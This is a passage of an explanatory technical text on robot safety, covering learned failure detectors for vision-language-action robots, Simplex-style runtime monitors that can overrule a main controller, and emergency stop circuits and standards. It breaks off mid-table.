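The guarantee also holds only for runs similar to the calibration runs. When Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. Lee and Har state that their guarantee does not extend to changed conditions, for which they rely on experiments.

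A threshold set from only a few calibration runs is unreliable even when conditions stay the same. Lee and Har used 20 successful runs to set thresholds on their real robots, as did Seligmann and colleagues. For a 5 per cent false-alarm target, the rule picks the score at position 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20, so the threshold is the highest score of all. One odd run can raise it so far that the detector misses most failures. The threshold can also be too low. There is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 runs come from the lowest-scoring 90 per cent of successful runs, and the true false-alarm rate is then above 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is an average over all the sets of 20 runs the engineers might have recorded. With fewer than 19 runs, the rule gives no threshold for this target.

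### Tests published in 2026

Several teams have since tried to improve on SAFE or to do without recordings of failures. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) retrained SAFE for changed conditions. The table gives their results alongside those of the detectors already introduced. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

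| Detector | Test | Accuracy | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | Six real tasks, two VLAs, about 80 runs of each VLA per task | Caught 33 to 100% of failures, with false alarms in 0 to 33% of successes | Not comparable (see below) |
| Altered copies (Lee and Har) | 6,000 simulated runs | Balanced accuracy 76% | 56% of the way through the run |
| Altered copies (Lee and Har) | 50 real runs of one task | Balanced accuracy 83% | 51% of the way through |
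| FailureSpot | 500 simulated runs for each of three VLAs | AUROC 50 to 83% on new tasks | Before the average start of failure, at its best threshold |
| SAFECAST | Simulated and real runs in changed conditions | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 on the real robot | No figure |
| ReAP | Four simulated combinations of VLA and benchmark | Balanced accuracy 80% | 41% of the way through |
| ReAP | Three real tasks | Balanced accuracy 80% | No separate figure |

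These papers calculate alarm times differently. Lee and Har average only over the failures their detector caught, while Liu and colleagues count each miss as an alarm at the end of the run. A detector that caught only one failure in ten, but early, would score very well by the first method and poorly by the second. Seligmann and colleagues use an index that combines earliness with the share of alarms that are real. The index's possible range shrinks as the robot fails more often, so a lower value on one task than on another does not mean the warnings came earlier.

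VLA-FAIL's results varied widely between tasks, although its thresholds all had the same 5 per cent target. With one VLA it caught every failure on a kitchen task, and with another it caught a third of the failures on a task with a mixer. The 33 per cent false-alarm rate came from a drawer task, where the plan comparison alone gave false alarms in 25 per cent of successful runs and the unfamiliarity measure alone in 12 per cent. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of them does. Some of the good figures are based on little data. On a stacking task with one VLA, the false-alarm rate was zero, but only one test run, about 2 per cent of the total, was successful.

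The two measures catch different failures. Comparing plans worked well when the arm moved jerkily, while checking for unfamiliar activations was better at detecting an arm that repeated the same useless movement. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its activations look ordinary and its plans agree.

#### When the failure began

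SAFE's training treats even the first second of a failed run as failure, although the robot might not drop a cup until a minute later. Ma and colleagues went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly strayed from its task. They also marked recoveries, so a run could contain a period of failure and still end in success. Marking every run this way would be slow, so FailureSpot first learns from warning signs in the plans, such as near-zero movement. People then mark only the runs it is least certain about, up to 15 per cent.

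With π0 on new tasks, FailureSpot distinguished failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 90.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for SAFE. OpenVLA plans one step at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. With OpenVLA, the same version of FailureSpot scored 63.0 per cent on steps and 50.3 per cent on whole runs, and the score for whole runs is no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

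Ma and colleagues also retested SAFE on the ten simulated tasks that Gu and colleagues had used, and got lower figures. The table shows SAFE's AUROC for whole runs of tasks held back from training.

| VLA | Gu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| π0-FAST | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| OpenVLA | 73.5% | 54.5% |

Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on seven tasks and tested it on three, while Ma and colleagues trained it on three and tested it on seven. Both sets of figures may therefore be right, and together they suggest that SAFE must be trained on a fair variety of tasks before it works on new ones.

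#### Changed conditions

Rajaprakash and colleagues had robots repeat tasks with extra objects on the table and with reworded instructions, and added these runs to SAFE's training and calibration data. The final tests on a real arm included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

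| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE with both VLAs, but with π0 a permanent alarm would have scored higher than either. F1 doesn't count correct silence during successful runs, so a permanent alarm scores well whenever failures are common. Its score of 0.73 implies that about 58 per cent of the test runs failed. The detectors' scores are averages over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90 per cent, and few operators would accept most of that range. Rajaprakash and colleagues computed SAFECAST's AUROC with π0 from a limited set of thresholds, so the reported 0.38, though below the 0.5 expected from guessing, can't be compared with the AUROC figures for the other detectors.

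#### Predicting risk before the robot moves

ReAP's forecasts depend on the planned movement. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor a plan from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. But forecasting was only slightly more accurate than using the current images alone. In the same simulated setting, the part that uses only current images reached 74 per cent, and the two parts together reached 77 per cent.

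On a real robot, ReAP scored 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 for stacking plates and 80 for picking up cubes, while SAFE scored 69, 89 and 68 on the same recordings. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, SAFE scored slightly higher for folding cloth. ReAP's predictor added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the VLA took to plan, so the robot would have time to cancel a movement. In these tests, however, the researchers only recorded the alarms and did not let them affect the robot. The other teams also scored their detectors on recorded runs, so none of these experiments measured how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

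#### A method that came first in one test and near the bottom in another

The results conflict most for RND. It was the best of five methods in Lee and Har's real-robot test, with an AUROC of 94.8 per cent against 86.2 for their own method. On the new real-robot tasks in Gu and colleagues' experiment, it scored 45.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

Lee and Har's robot had a single task, putting a cup in a box, and the test replaced the green cup from its training with a black one. They suggest that unfamiliarity and failure tend to go together in such a narrow setting. When the whole task is new, successful runs look unfamiliar too. Lee and Har's simulations support this explanation, since RND's AUROC ranged from 97 per cent on one set of changed tasks to 54 per cent on another. RND might be a reasonable choice for a warehouse robot that repeats one task, but it would be a poor choice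 for a household robot that often gets new instructions.

### When failures are rare

In most of these tests, a large share of the runs failed. In SAFE's real-robot data, exactly half did, because the researchers collected equal numbers of successful and failed runs. A robot would have to fail less often than that to stay in service, and the share of alarms that are real drops sharply as failures become rarer.

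Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of failures and gives false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, which is better than almost any result above. If a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 20, the detector catches 19 of the failures and raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 successful runs. The operator gets 68 alarms, of which 19 are real.

| Failures in 1,000 tasks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
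|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. An unchanged detector's alarms therefore become less trustworthy as VLAs improve and fail less often.

Whether 68 alarms are worth having depends on how much time they waste and save. If a false alarm wastes one minute and catching a failure early saves ten, the detector wastes 49 minutes and saves 190. A detector that caught 80 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 20 per cent of successes, would have ReAP's balanced accuracy. It would raise 16 real alarms and 196 false ones, wasting 196 minutes and saving 160, so the operator would do better to switch it off. If the robot called a person at every alarm, that person would find nothing wrong 12 times out of 13, and might stop looking carefully.

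### Task failure and danger

These calculations count only the time lost to a failure, which is usually the only harm. But a robot can also complete its task in a dangerous way.

| | Nobody in danger | Somebody in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeds** | The cup is in the box. | The knife is on the plate, but the arm swung the blade past someone's hand on the way. |
| **Task fails** | The gripper closes beside the cup, and the time runs out. | The arm drops a pan of hot water next to a child. |

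The experiments in this section measure whether the task fails. Gu and colleagues label a run as a failure if the robot does not accomplish its task, and Ma and colleagues label a step as a failure if the robot has stopped making meaningful progress. Lee and Har also count a run as a failure if they had to end it early for safety, which comes closest to including danger. They do not report those runs separately, so their results do not show how many dangerous moments the detector caught.

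One of the 13 tasks for SAFE's real arm was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the arm had swung the blade past a technician's hand and then put the knife down correctly, the run would have counted as a success, and training would have pushed SAFE's score down at every step, including the dangerous one. If a calibration run like this still got a high score, it would raise the threshold and make later alarms less likely. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the labels do not record the danger.

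Some signals probably respond to both task failure and dangerous motion. Seligmann and colleagues report that comparing plans catches many failures in which the arm moves dangerously, and an arm that keeps changing its plan can be a hazard to people nearby whether or not it finishes the task. But they warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people, which raises the question of whether a learned monitor should be part of a safety function at all. A high failure score also does not show whether the robot can safely stop at that moment, so that needs a separate monitor.

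To test for danger directly, researchers would have to label runs by what happened to people and objects, such as the smallest distance between the blade and a hand, or the greatest force on anything the arm touched. A scanner and a speed rule like the one in the previous section could detect, without a neural network, that the knife was moving too fast near the hand, but they would not detect that the gripper was empty.

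## Independent monitors that can overrule the main controller

In the experiments on learned failure detectors, the alarms had no effect on the robot. To prevent harm, a monitor must be able to transfer control from the main controller to something safer. Sha (2001) proposed the Simplex architecture for this purpose, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". It belongs to a family of methods that engineers now call runtime assurance.

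Simplex has four parts. A complex main controller drives the robot in normal conditions. A fallback controller is simpler, and engineers can verify that it keeps the robot safe. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe from its current state, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to be able to do the main controller's job. For example, a delivery robot's fallback might only brake.

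*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that is verified. The system uses the fast program's answer if it finishes on time and a simple check confirms that the list is in order. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

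A robot's commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a steering angle, for example, is right. Simplex instead accepts any command that leaves the robot in a state from which the fallback can recover. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second, simpler controller based on the older 747's.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

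### One decision cycle

A crash can become unavoidable before a robot has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback controller before the danger becomes visible, while that controller can still keep the robot safe.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, turn this into a procedure that the monitor repeats at a fixed interval:

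1. Read the robot's current state.
2. If the main controller is in charge, work out every state the robot could reach within the next two intervals, whatever commands it receives. If the fallback could not keep the robot safe from one of those states, switch to the fallback.
3. If the fallback is in charge, return control only when no command could take the robot out of the safe region within two intervals.
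4. Otherwise, change nothing.

The monitor looks two intervals ahead because the robot may cross the limit just after a check. One interval can pass before the next check, and another before the fallback sends its first command. The stricter condition for returning control prevents the robot from switching back and forth between controllers at the limit.

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, its top speed, and can brake at 2 m/s². The monitor runs every 0.15 s, the interval in one of Desai and colleagues' code examples, so the delay can reach 0.3 s. The position estimate may be wrong by up to 0.4 m.

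| Reason | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2² / (2 × 2) | 1.0 m |
| Delay | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 m |
| Position error | allowance | 0.4 m |
| **Switching distance** | | **2.0 m** |

If the position estimate is exactly right, the robot stops at least 0.4 m from the wall. If the robot is 0.4 m closer to the wall than estimated and the delay is as long as possible, it stops just as it reaches the wall.

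### Takeovers in simulation

Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone between random points for 104 hours, with fixed, known obstacles and no wind. On a short course, the main controller alone needed 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. The fallback controller alone needed 24 seconds, and the two combined needed 14. Over the 104 hours, fallback controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the main controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time.

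The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every case the monitor had ordered the switch, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time. Desai and colleagues had proved that the drone would stay in the safe region if each program ran on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. They believed a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

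In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Their monitor runs every 0.05 s. They made the main controller dangerous by reversing its steering for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the monitor only needed to look one interval ahead to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path. They then added wheel slip and sensor noise and sent the robot around a circular path.

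| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m |
| 0.10 s | 1.69 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m |

Jäger and colleagues chose 0.5 s because the fallback took over earlier than necessary with 0.75 s. In ten runs on a winding path with the 0.5 s setting, the robot strayed at most 0.89 m, within the 1 m limit. However, the evidence for that limit now came from a few dozen simulated runs rather than the original analysis, whose equations left out wheel slip.

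The monitor needed 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of the 50 ms available. The researchers gave the robot two fallbacks, a slow one that could recover from more positions and a fast one that recovered sooner. With both, the main controller could stray 0.44 m on average before the monitor overruled it, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one.

When a robot has several monitors, their fallbacks can conflict. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, simulated delivery robots with one monitor for collisions, one for leaving the permitted area and one for the battery. One monitor's fallback may require the robot to wait while another's requires it to drive to the charger. The researchers gave the collision monitor the highest priority and the battery monitor the lowest, so a robot that waits too long for others to pass could run out of power. According to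 *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work has focused mostly on immediate dangers such as collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

### When the position is wrong by a metre

Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels have slipped, and its position estimate is wrong by 1 m instead of 0.4 m. The monitor uses the same estimate as the main controller. When the estimated distance to the wall falls to 2.0 m, the true distance is 1.0 m. The robot covers 0.6 m of that during the delay, which leaves 0.4 m for braking. It hits the wall at

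√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.4) = √2.4 = 1.55 m/s

The monitor, the switch, the fallback and the brakes all worked as designed. The designer could allow for a 1 m error by switching at 2.6 m, but the robot would then brake for walls it could safely approach, and an error of 1.5 m would still cause a crash.

The tests above show how well a monitor can contain a bad controller, but not what happens when the monitor has the wrong position. Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds, and the satellite positions in Jäger and colleagues' simulation contained no errors.

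If the monitor has its own laser scanner, which measures the distance to the wall directly and to within 0.1 m, it has to switch at 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7 m. The robot then stops in time even if the main controller's position estimate is wrong by 1 m or 10 m. It can also get 0.3 m closer to the wall before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor needs a smaller allowance for error.

### What to separate, and what it costs

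A monitor can have its own sensor, its own computer or its own algorithm, and each protects against different faults.

| Separate part | Protects against | Does not protect against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A wrong position estimate or a broken main sensor | Conditions that mislead both sensors | Hardware, calibration and extra false alarms |
| Computer | Crashes, overload and attacks on the main software | A wrong reading that both computers use | Weight, power and communication delays |
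| Algorithm | A programming error in one version | A mistake in the shared specification | A second program to develop and verify |

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper alternative to a separate computer by dividing one circuit board between two isolated virtual machines, which are software environments that behave like separate computers. One ran a neural network that steered a rover along a corridor. The other ran the monitor, controlled the motors and had no internet connection. As obstacles got closer, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and finally stopped it.

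The rover stopped without a collision when the researchers drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network requested, and the monitor capped those speeds when the rover was near the walls.

This protects the monitor from the network, but not from a bad sensor. Like Benjumea and colleagues' monitor, this one uses the same laser scanner as the software it checks, so the monitor and the software could both miss a glass door. The two virtual machines also share a board and its power supply.

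The separation took considerable work. Nesti and colleagues had to assign each sensor and port to one side, and the monitor's side of the rover needed two processor cores. When they used the same design to balance an inverted pendulum, computing a command and passing it between the sides took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available. Two separate boards would share less, but they would add size, weight and power consumption, which small robots can rarely accommodate.

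A second algorithm can share the faults of the first, which limits how much it helps. In several experiments, separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and many of their faults were similar, mostly because of mistakes in the specification. If two teams had worked from Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, neither would have found the missing rule about ignoring early touchdown signals. Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is more robust. The fallback in Simplex differs from the main controller, but it helps mainly because it is simple enough to verify.

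For the warehouse robot, a separate sensor is the most valuable of the three, because only a new measurement can reveal that its estimated position is wrong. The scanner should also send its data directly to the monitor, because a fault in the main computer can delay or alter any data that passes through it.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a circuit that detects when a program has stopped. It counts down, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. A heartbeat lets one program or computer detect that another has stopped. One sends a short message at regular intervals, and the other raises an alarm if the messages stop.

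Suppose the warehouse robot's program resets the watchdog timer every 20 ms, and the timer runs out 100 ms after the last reset. If the program freezes while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot travels up to 0.2 m before the watchdog reacts, and the designer has to add that to the switching distance.

But a program can reset its timer on schedule while its internal state is wrong. In each cycle, it reads the sensors, updates its position estimate, sends a speed command and resets the timer. A 1 m error in that estimate does not slow any of these steps. Schiaparelli's software kept running after it had calculated that the lander was underground. If a separate part of the program sends the heartbeat, the heartbeat can continue even after the part that steers has frozen.

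Designers can make the heartbeat harder to send by mistake. They can let the program send it only after every important task reports that it has finished. The message can include the time of the latest sensor reading, which exposes a program that keeps processing old data. It can also include the answer to a calculation chosen by the receiver, which exposes some processor faults. Nesti and colleagues' monitor for the pendulum checked that the network's commands were new, so it could detect a missed deadline but not a new command that was wrong. None of these checks compares the robot's position with its surroundings.

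### Who checks the monitor

When the monitor and the main controller disagree, either could be faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem in 1967 for computers that test one another. They assumed that a working unit always judges correctly and that a faulty one may give any result. To identify up to t faulty units, a system then needs at least

2t + 1 units

This is the limit on sensors given earlier, (N − 1) / 2, rearranged. With only 2t units, the tests could split them into two halves of t units, where every unit passes the units in its own half and fails those in the other. No analysis of these results can determine which half is faulty, because faulty units in either half could have produced them.

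When a monitor and a main controller disagree, there is no third unit to show which is at fault. Simplex always gives control to the monitor, which prevents an accident if the main controller was wrong but stops the robot unnecessarily if the monitor was. This rule doesn't help when a faulty monitor misses a hazard, because it then raises no disagreement. A monitor may be needed only once a year, so it could be broken for months before anyone finds out.

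Self-tests look for such hidden failures. When the robot starts up, the monitor can order a stop and check that power to the motors really falls. A scanner can regularly measure a reference target inside its own housing. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates such tests by their diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

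Under the standard, coverage is low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 and high from 99. If a monitor fails dangerously once per million hours, a company that runs 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each can expect four such failures a year. With 60 per cent coverage, the tests miss 1.6 of them a year, and with 99 per cent they miss one every 25 years. The tests also have to run often enough to find a failure before the robot needs the monitor. For designs with a single channel and a separate test, the standard normally calls for at least 100 tests for each time the safety function has to act.

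Diagnostic coverage applies to component failures, such as a stuck relay or a dead sensor. A monitor that allows for a position error of 0.4 m when the real error is 1 m has no broken component and would pass a self-test with 99 per cent coverage. Only a better analysis of the design or an independent measurement can reveal that mistake.

### Simple or learned monitors

A simple monitor stops the robot for many harmless things because it measures little more than distance and speed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, measured this effect in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They replayed a neural network's driving commands from an empty road, so that the commands did not respond to obstacles. The simple monitor used lidar and geometry to find obstacles, and braked to a full stop when the network had missed one nearby. A second version also received the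 network's estimate of where the lanes were. It braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only released the accelerator for those in the next lane.

| Ten runs of each | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Simple monitor | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor with learned lane data | 0 | 7 |

The simple monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped nine of the ten cars that were in no danger. Lane data reduced the unnecessary stops to three.

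According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety function from using unverifiable learned outputs. They argue that lane data should be an exception. A car with faulty lane detection could drift into oncoming traffic anyway, so its safety already depends on correct lane data. Their proof requires any learned output the monitor uses to be independent of the obstacle detector the monitor is checking.

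The proof assumes that only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle causes one, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault causes the monitor to make this error. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃.

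| Monitor | Chance of an accident when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 92% |
| With learned lane data | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 56% |
| Simple | f₁ | 20% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on f₃, which they did not measure. If every lane fault misled the monitor, the system would be no safer than one without a monitor. The two failures may also occur together more often than independent failures would, because one neural network computes both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The tests do not cover this case because they assume correct lane data, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

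The same researchers also tried having the monitor send the obstacle's location to the main controller when it rejects a plan, so that the controller can make a new one. The monitor checks the new plan as strictly as the first and brakes if that plan fails too. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Replanning makes the robot stop less often without making the monitor depend on a neural network, so it seems the better option for any robot whose planner can respond in time.

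Simple monitors cannot detect every danger. A distance rule cannot tell a pan of hot water from an empty one. A learned monitor might, but it is hard to show that it does so reliably enough. Industrial robots commonly have to meet a level of ISO 13849-1 that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a learned monitor's mistakes are similarly rare, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous miss. A thousand robots running day and night would take four months, and engineers might have to start again after retraining the network. The learned detectors described earlier often missed a substantial share of failures.

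Supporters of learned monitors can reply that a proof about a simple monitor covers less than it appears to. Bansal and colleagues' lidar method is guaranteed to detect only obstacles that are tall enough for their distance. The guarantee that the car will stop in time also assumes that obstacles are not moving towards the car, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have not settled how AI may be used in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to AI. It distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. But it gives only guidance, so a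 manufacturer cannot certify a monitor against it. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO and IEC have also been working on TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements for AI in safety functions generally.

Until such requirements exist, a designer can use both kinds of monitor if the learned one can slow or stop the robot but cannot cancel a stop triggered by the simple one. A mistake by the learned monitor then either causes a delay or leaves the robot with the simple monitor's protection. Bansal and colleagues use lane data in the opposite way, to let the car continue where the simple monitor would have braked. The more cautious arrangement assumes that an unnecessary stop is harmless, which is not true of every robot.

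## How an emergency stop works

When a person who sees danger presses the red emergency stop button, a short chain of switches stops the motors, whatever the robot's software has calculated. The button works just as well when the delivery robot has slid to the kerb but its recorded position is a metre further back. A monitor can stop a robot in time only if it measures the right quantity and its designer chose the right limits, but an emergency stop doesn't depend on either.

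### From the button to the brakes

In a common design, the button contains two contacts, each in its own wire. While the robot runs, both contacts are closed, and current flows through both wires to a safety relay, a device that checks for both currents. The relay holds closed two larger switches, called contactors, which sit one after the other in the motors' power supply. Pressing the button forces its two contacts apart. The currents stop, the relay opens both contactors, and the motors lose power. Springs then apply the brakes, which need current to stay released.

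Each step happens because a current stops, so a cut cable or a loose plug has the same effect as pressing the button. The duplicated parts protect against a switch that fails to open, for example because a high current has welded its contacts together.

| Fault | Effect | How the relay detects it |
|---|---|---|
| One wire breaks | The robot stops at once | One current is missing |
| One button contact sticks closed | The other contact still stops the robot | One current continues after a press, so the relay refuses to reset |
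| One contactor welds shut | The other contactor still cuts the power | A small test contact, linked mechanically to the welded one, stays open, so the relay refuses to reset |
| The two wires touch | The button still works, but a stuck contact could now disable it | Many relays send test pulses down each wire and notice if they appear on the other |
| Both contactors weld shut | The motors keep their power | The relay refuses to reset, but the robot has already failed to stop |

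A single fault can cause the failure in the last row. Both contactors carry the same current, so a short circuit in a motor could weld both shut at once. Designers therefore add fuses and choose contactors rated well above the normal load.

A welded contactor goes unnoticed until something tries to open the circuit, but switching the robot off through that circuit after each shift would reveal the fault within a day. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to let users test safety functions where applicable.

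Many newer robots use a motor drive function called safe torque off instead of contactors. It blocks the signals that the drive's transistors need to turn the motor. Robots with many buttons, gates and scanners often use a safety controller instead of a relay. The controller is a computer, typically with two processors that check each other. It runs a small program that engineers test separately from the navigation software.

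The stop signal bypasses the main computer because that computer may have frozen, may be causing the danger, or may respond too late, as it did in the crashes of Desai and colleagues' simulated drone. Other programs can't delay a relay. The main computer usually receives a copy of the signal so it can record the stop, but the motors lose power whether or not it responds.

### Three stop categories

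IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes all three.

| Category | What happens to the motors | Allowed for an emergency stop under ISO 13850? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power at once | Yes |
| 1 | They bring the robot to a controlled stop, then lose power | Yes |
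| 2 | They bring the robot to a controlled stop and keep their power | No |

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, does not permit category 2 stops, which leave the motor powered after the machine has stopped. A Canadian standard, CSA C22.2 No. 301, does permit them, according to *Stop Categories*, a guide for machine builders. The objection to category 2 is that a fault in the drive could make the motor move again and injure someone a second time while they are freeing a trapped hand.

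A category 0 stop depends least on working electronics, but it is not always the shortest. Suppose a warehouse robot travelling at 2 m/s has only a weak parking brake, which slows it at 0.5 m/s². With the power off, it rolls 4 m before stopping. If its motors can brake at 2 m/s², a category 1 stop takes 1 m.

A category 1 stop uses the drive to brake, so a timer limits how long the drive keeps its power. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* match safe torque off to category 0 and SS1-t to category 1. SS1-t removes the motor's torque after a fixed time, whether or not the robot has slowed down. The warehouse robot needs one second to stop, so its designer might set the timer to 1.2 s. If the drive fails to brake, the robot travels 2.4 m in that time and still has to stop using its parking brake.

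The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". These aims can conflict, as when cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall. The Regulation also permits the stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as opening a gripper that has closed on someone's hand.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) sets safety requirements for industrial robots and treats emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains these stops using an extract from ISO 10218-2:2025, the companion standard for complete robot installations.

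| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Normal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A person presses the button | A safeguard, such as a scanner or a gate switch | An operator ends the work |
| What it stops | All hazardous functions | The hazardous functions that the safeguard controls | The robot, without dropping its load |
| Default reliability | Performance level c | Performance level d | Not in the extract |

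Under ISO 13849-1, performance level c requires fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d requires fewer than one. By default, the emergency stop may therefore be less reliable than the protective stop, which seems backwards.

The likely reason is that people should not depend on the emergency stop for everyday protection. As Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* notes, it does not prevent exposure to a hazard, so standards class it as a complementary measure. A scanner may have to stop a robot for passers-by fifty times a day, whereas the emergency stop should be needed only after something else has failed. The older edition generally required level d for both kinds of stop. Designers can depart from the new defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

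Umbreit adds in the IBF Solutions article that the normal stop is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Without a convenient alternative, operators may press the emergency stop at the end of every shift.

ISO 10218-1 does not apply to service robots that the public can approach, or to the hazards of a moving platform that carries an arm, so it covers neither the delivery robot nor the driving of the warehouse robot. Designers of mobile robots still use the same three kinds of stop.

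### Reset and restart

Suppose a box jams under the warehouse robot. One technician presses the emergency stop, and another reaches under the robot to pull the box out. The first technician, who can't see the second, then turns the button to release it. If releasing the button restarted the motors, the robot could crush the second technician's arm.

Emergency stop buttons latch, so they stay pressed until someone deliberately releases them. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching and manual reset compulsory in the second edition of ISO 13850. According to the summary of the current edition in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, resetting the button must not restart the machine. It only allows a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command after checking that nobody is in the way.

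After a protective stop, unlike an emergency stop, a robot can restart without a person's help. The Machinery Regulation allows this for a machine in automatic mode, provided that restarting creates no hazard. The warehouse robot can wait for a pedestrian to pass and then drive on, as long as its scanner covers the places where someone could still be standing.

### Checking the internal state after a stop

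The emergency stop works even when the internal state is wrong, but it can also make a correct one wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot has strong mechanical brakes that lock its wheels at 2 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, it slides

2² / (2 × 0.4 × 9.8) = 0.51 m

and its wheel counter records none of this. The monitor in the previous section allowed for a position error of 0.4 m. If the robot restarts with its old position, then in the worst case the monitor switches to the fallback too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s.

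People can also push the robot out of an aisle while its brakes are released, and if its wheel sensors are off, it won't record the movement. A filter that rejects position readings far from its prediction might then discard correct ones for hours, as in the kidnapped robot problem. Before the robot resumes work, its software has to treat much of what it recorded before the stop as out of date.

| Recorded before the stop | What may have happened since | Check before restarting |
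|---|---|---|
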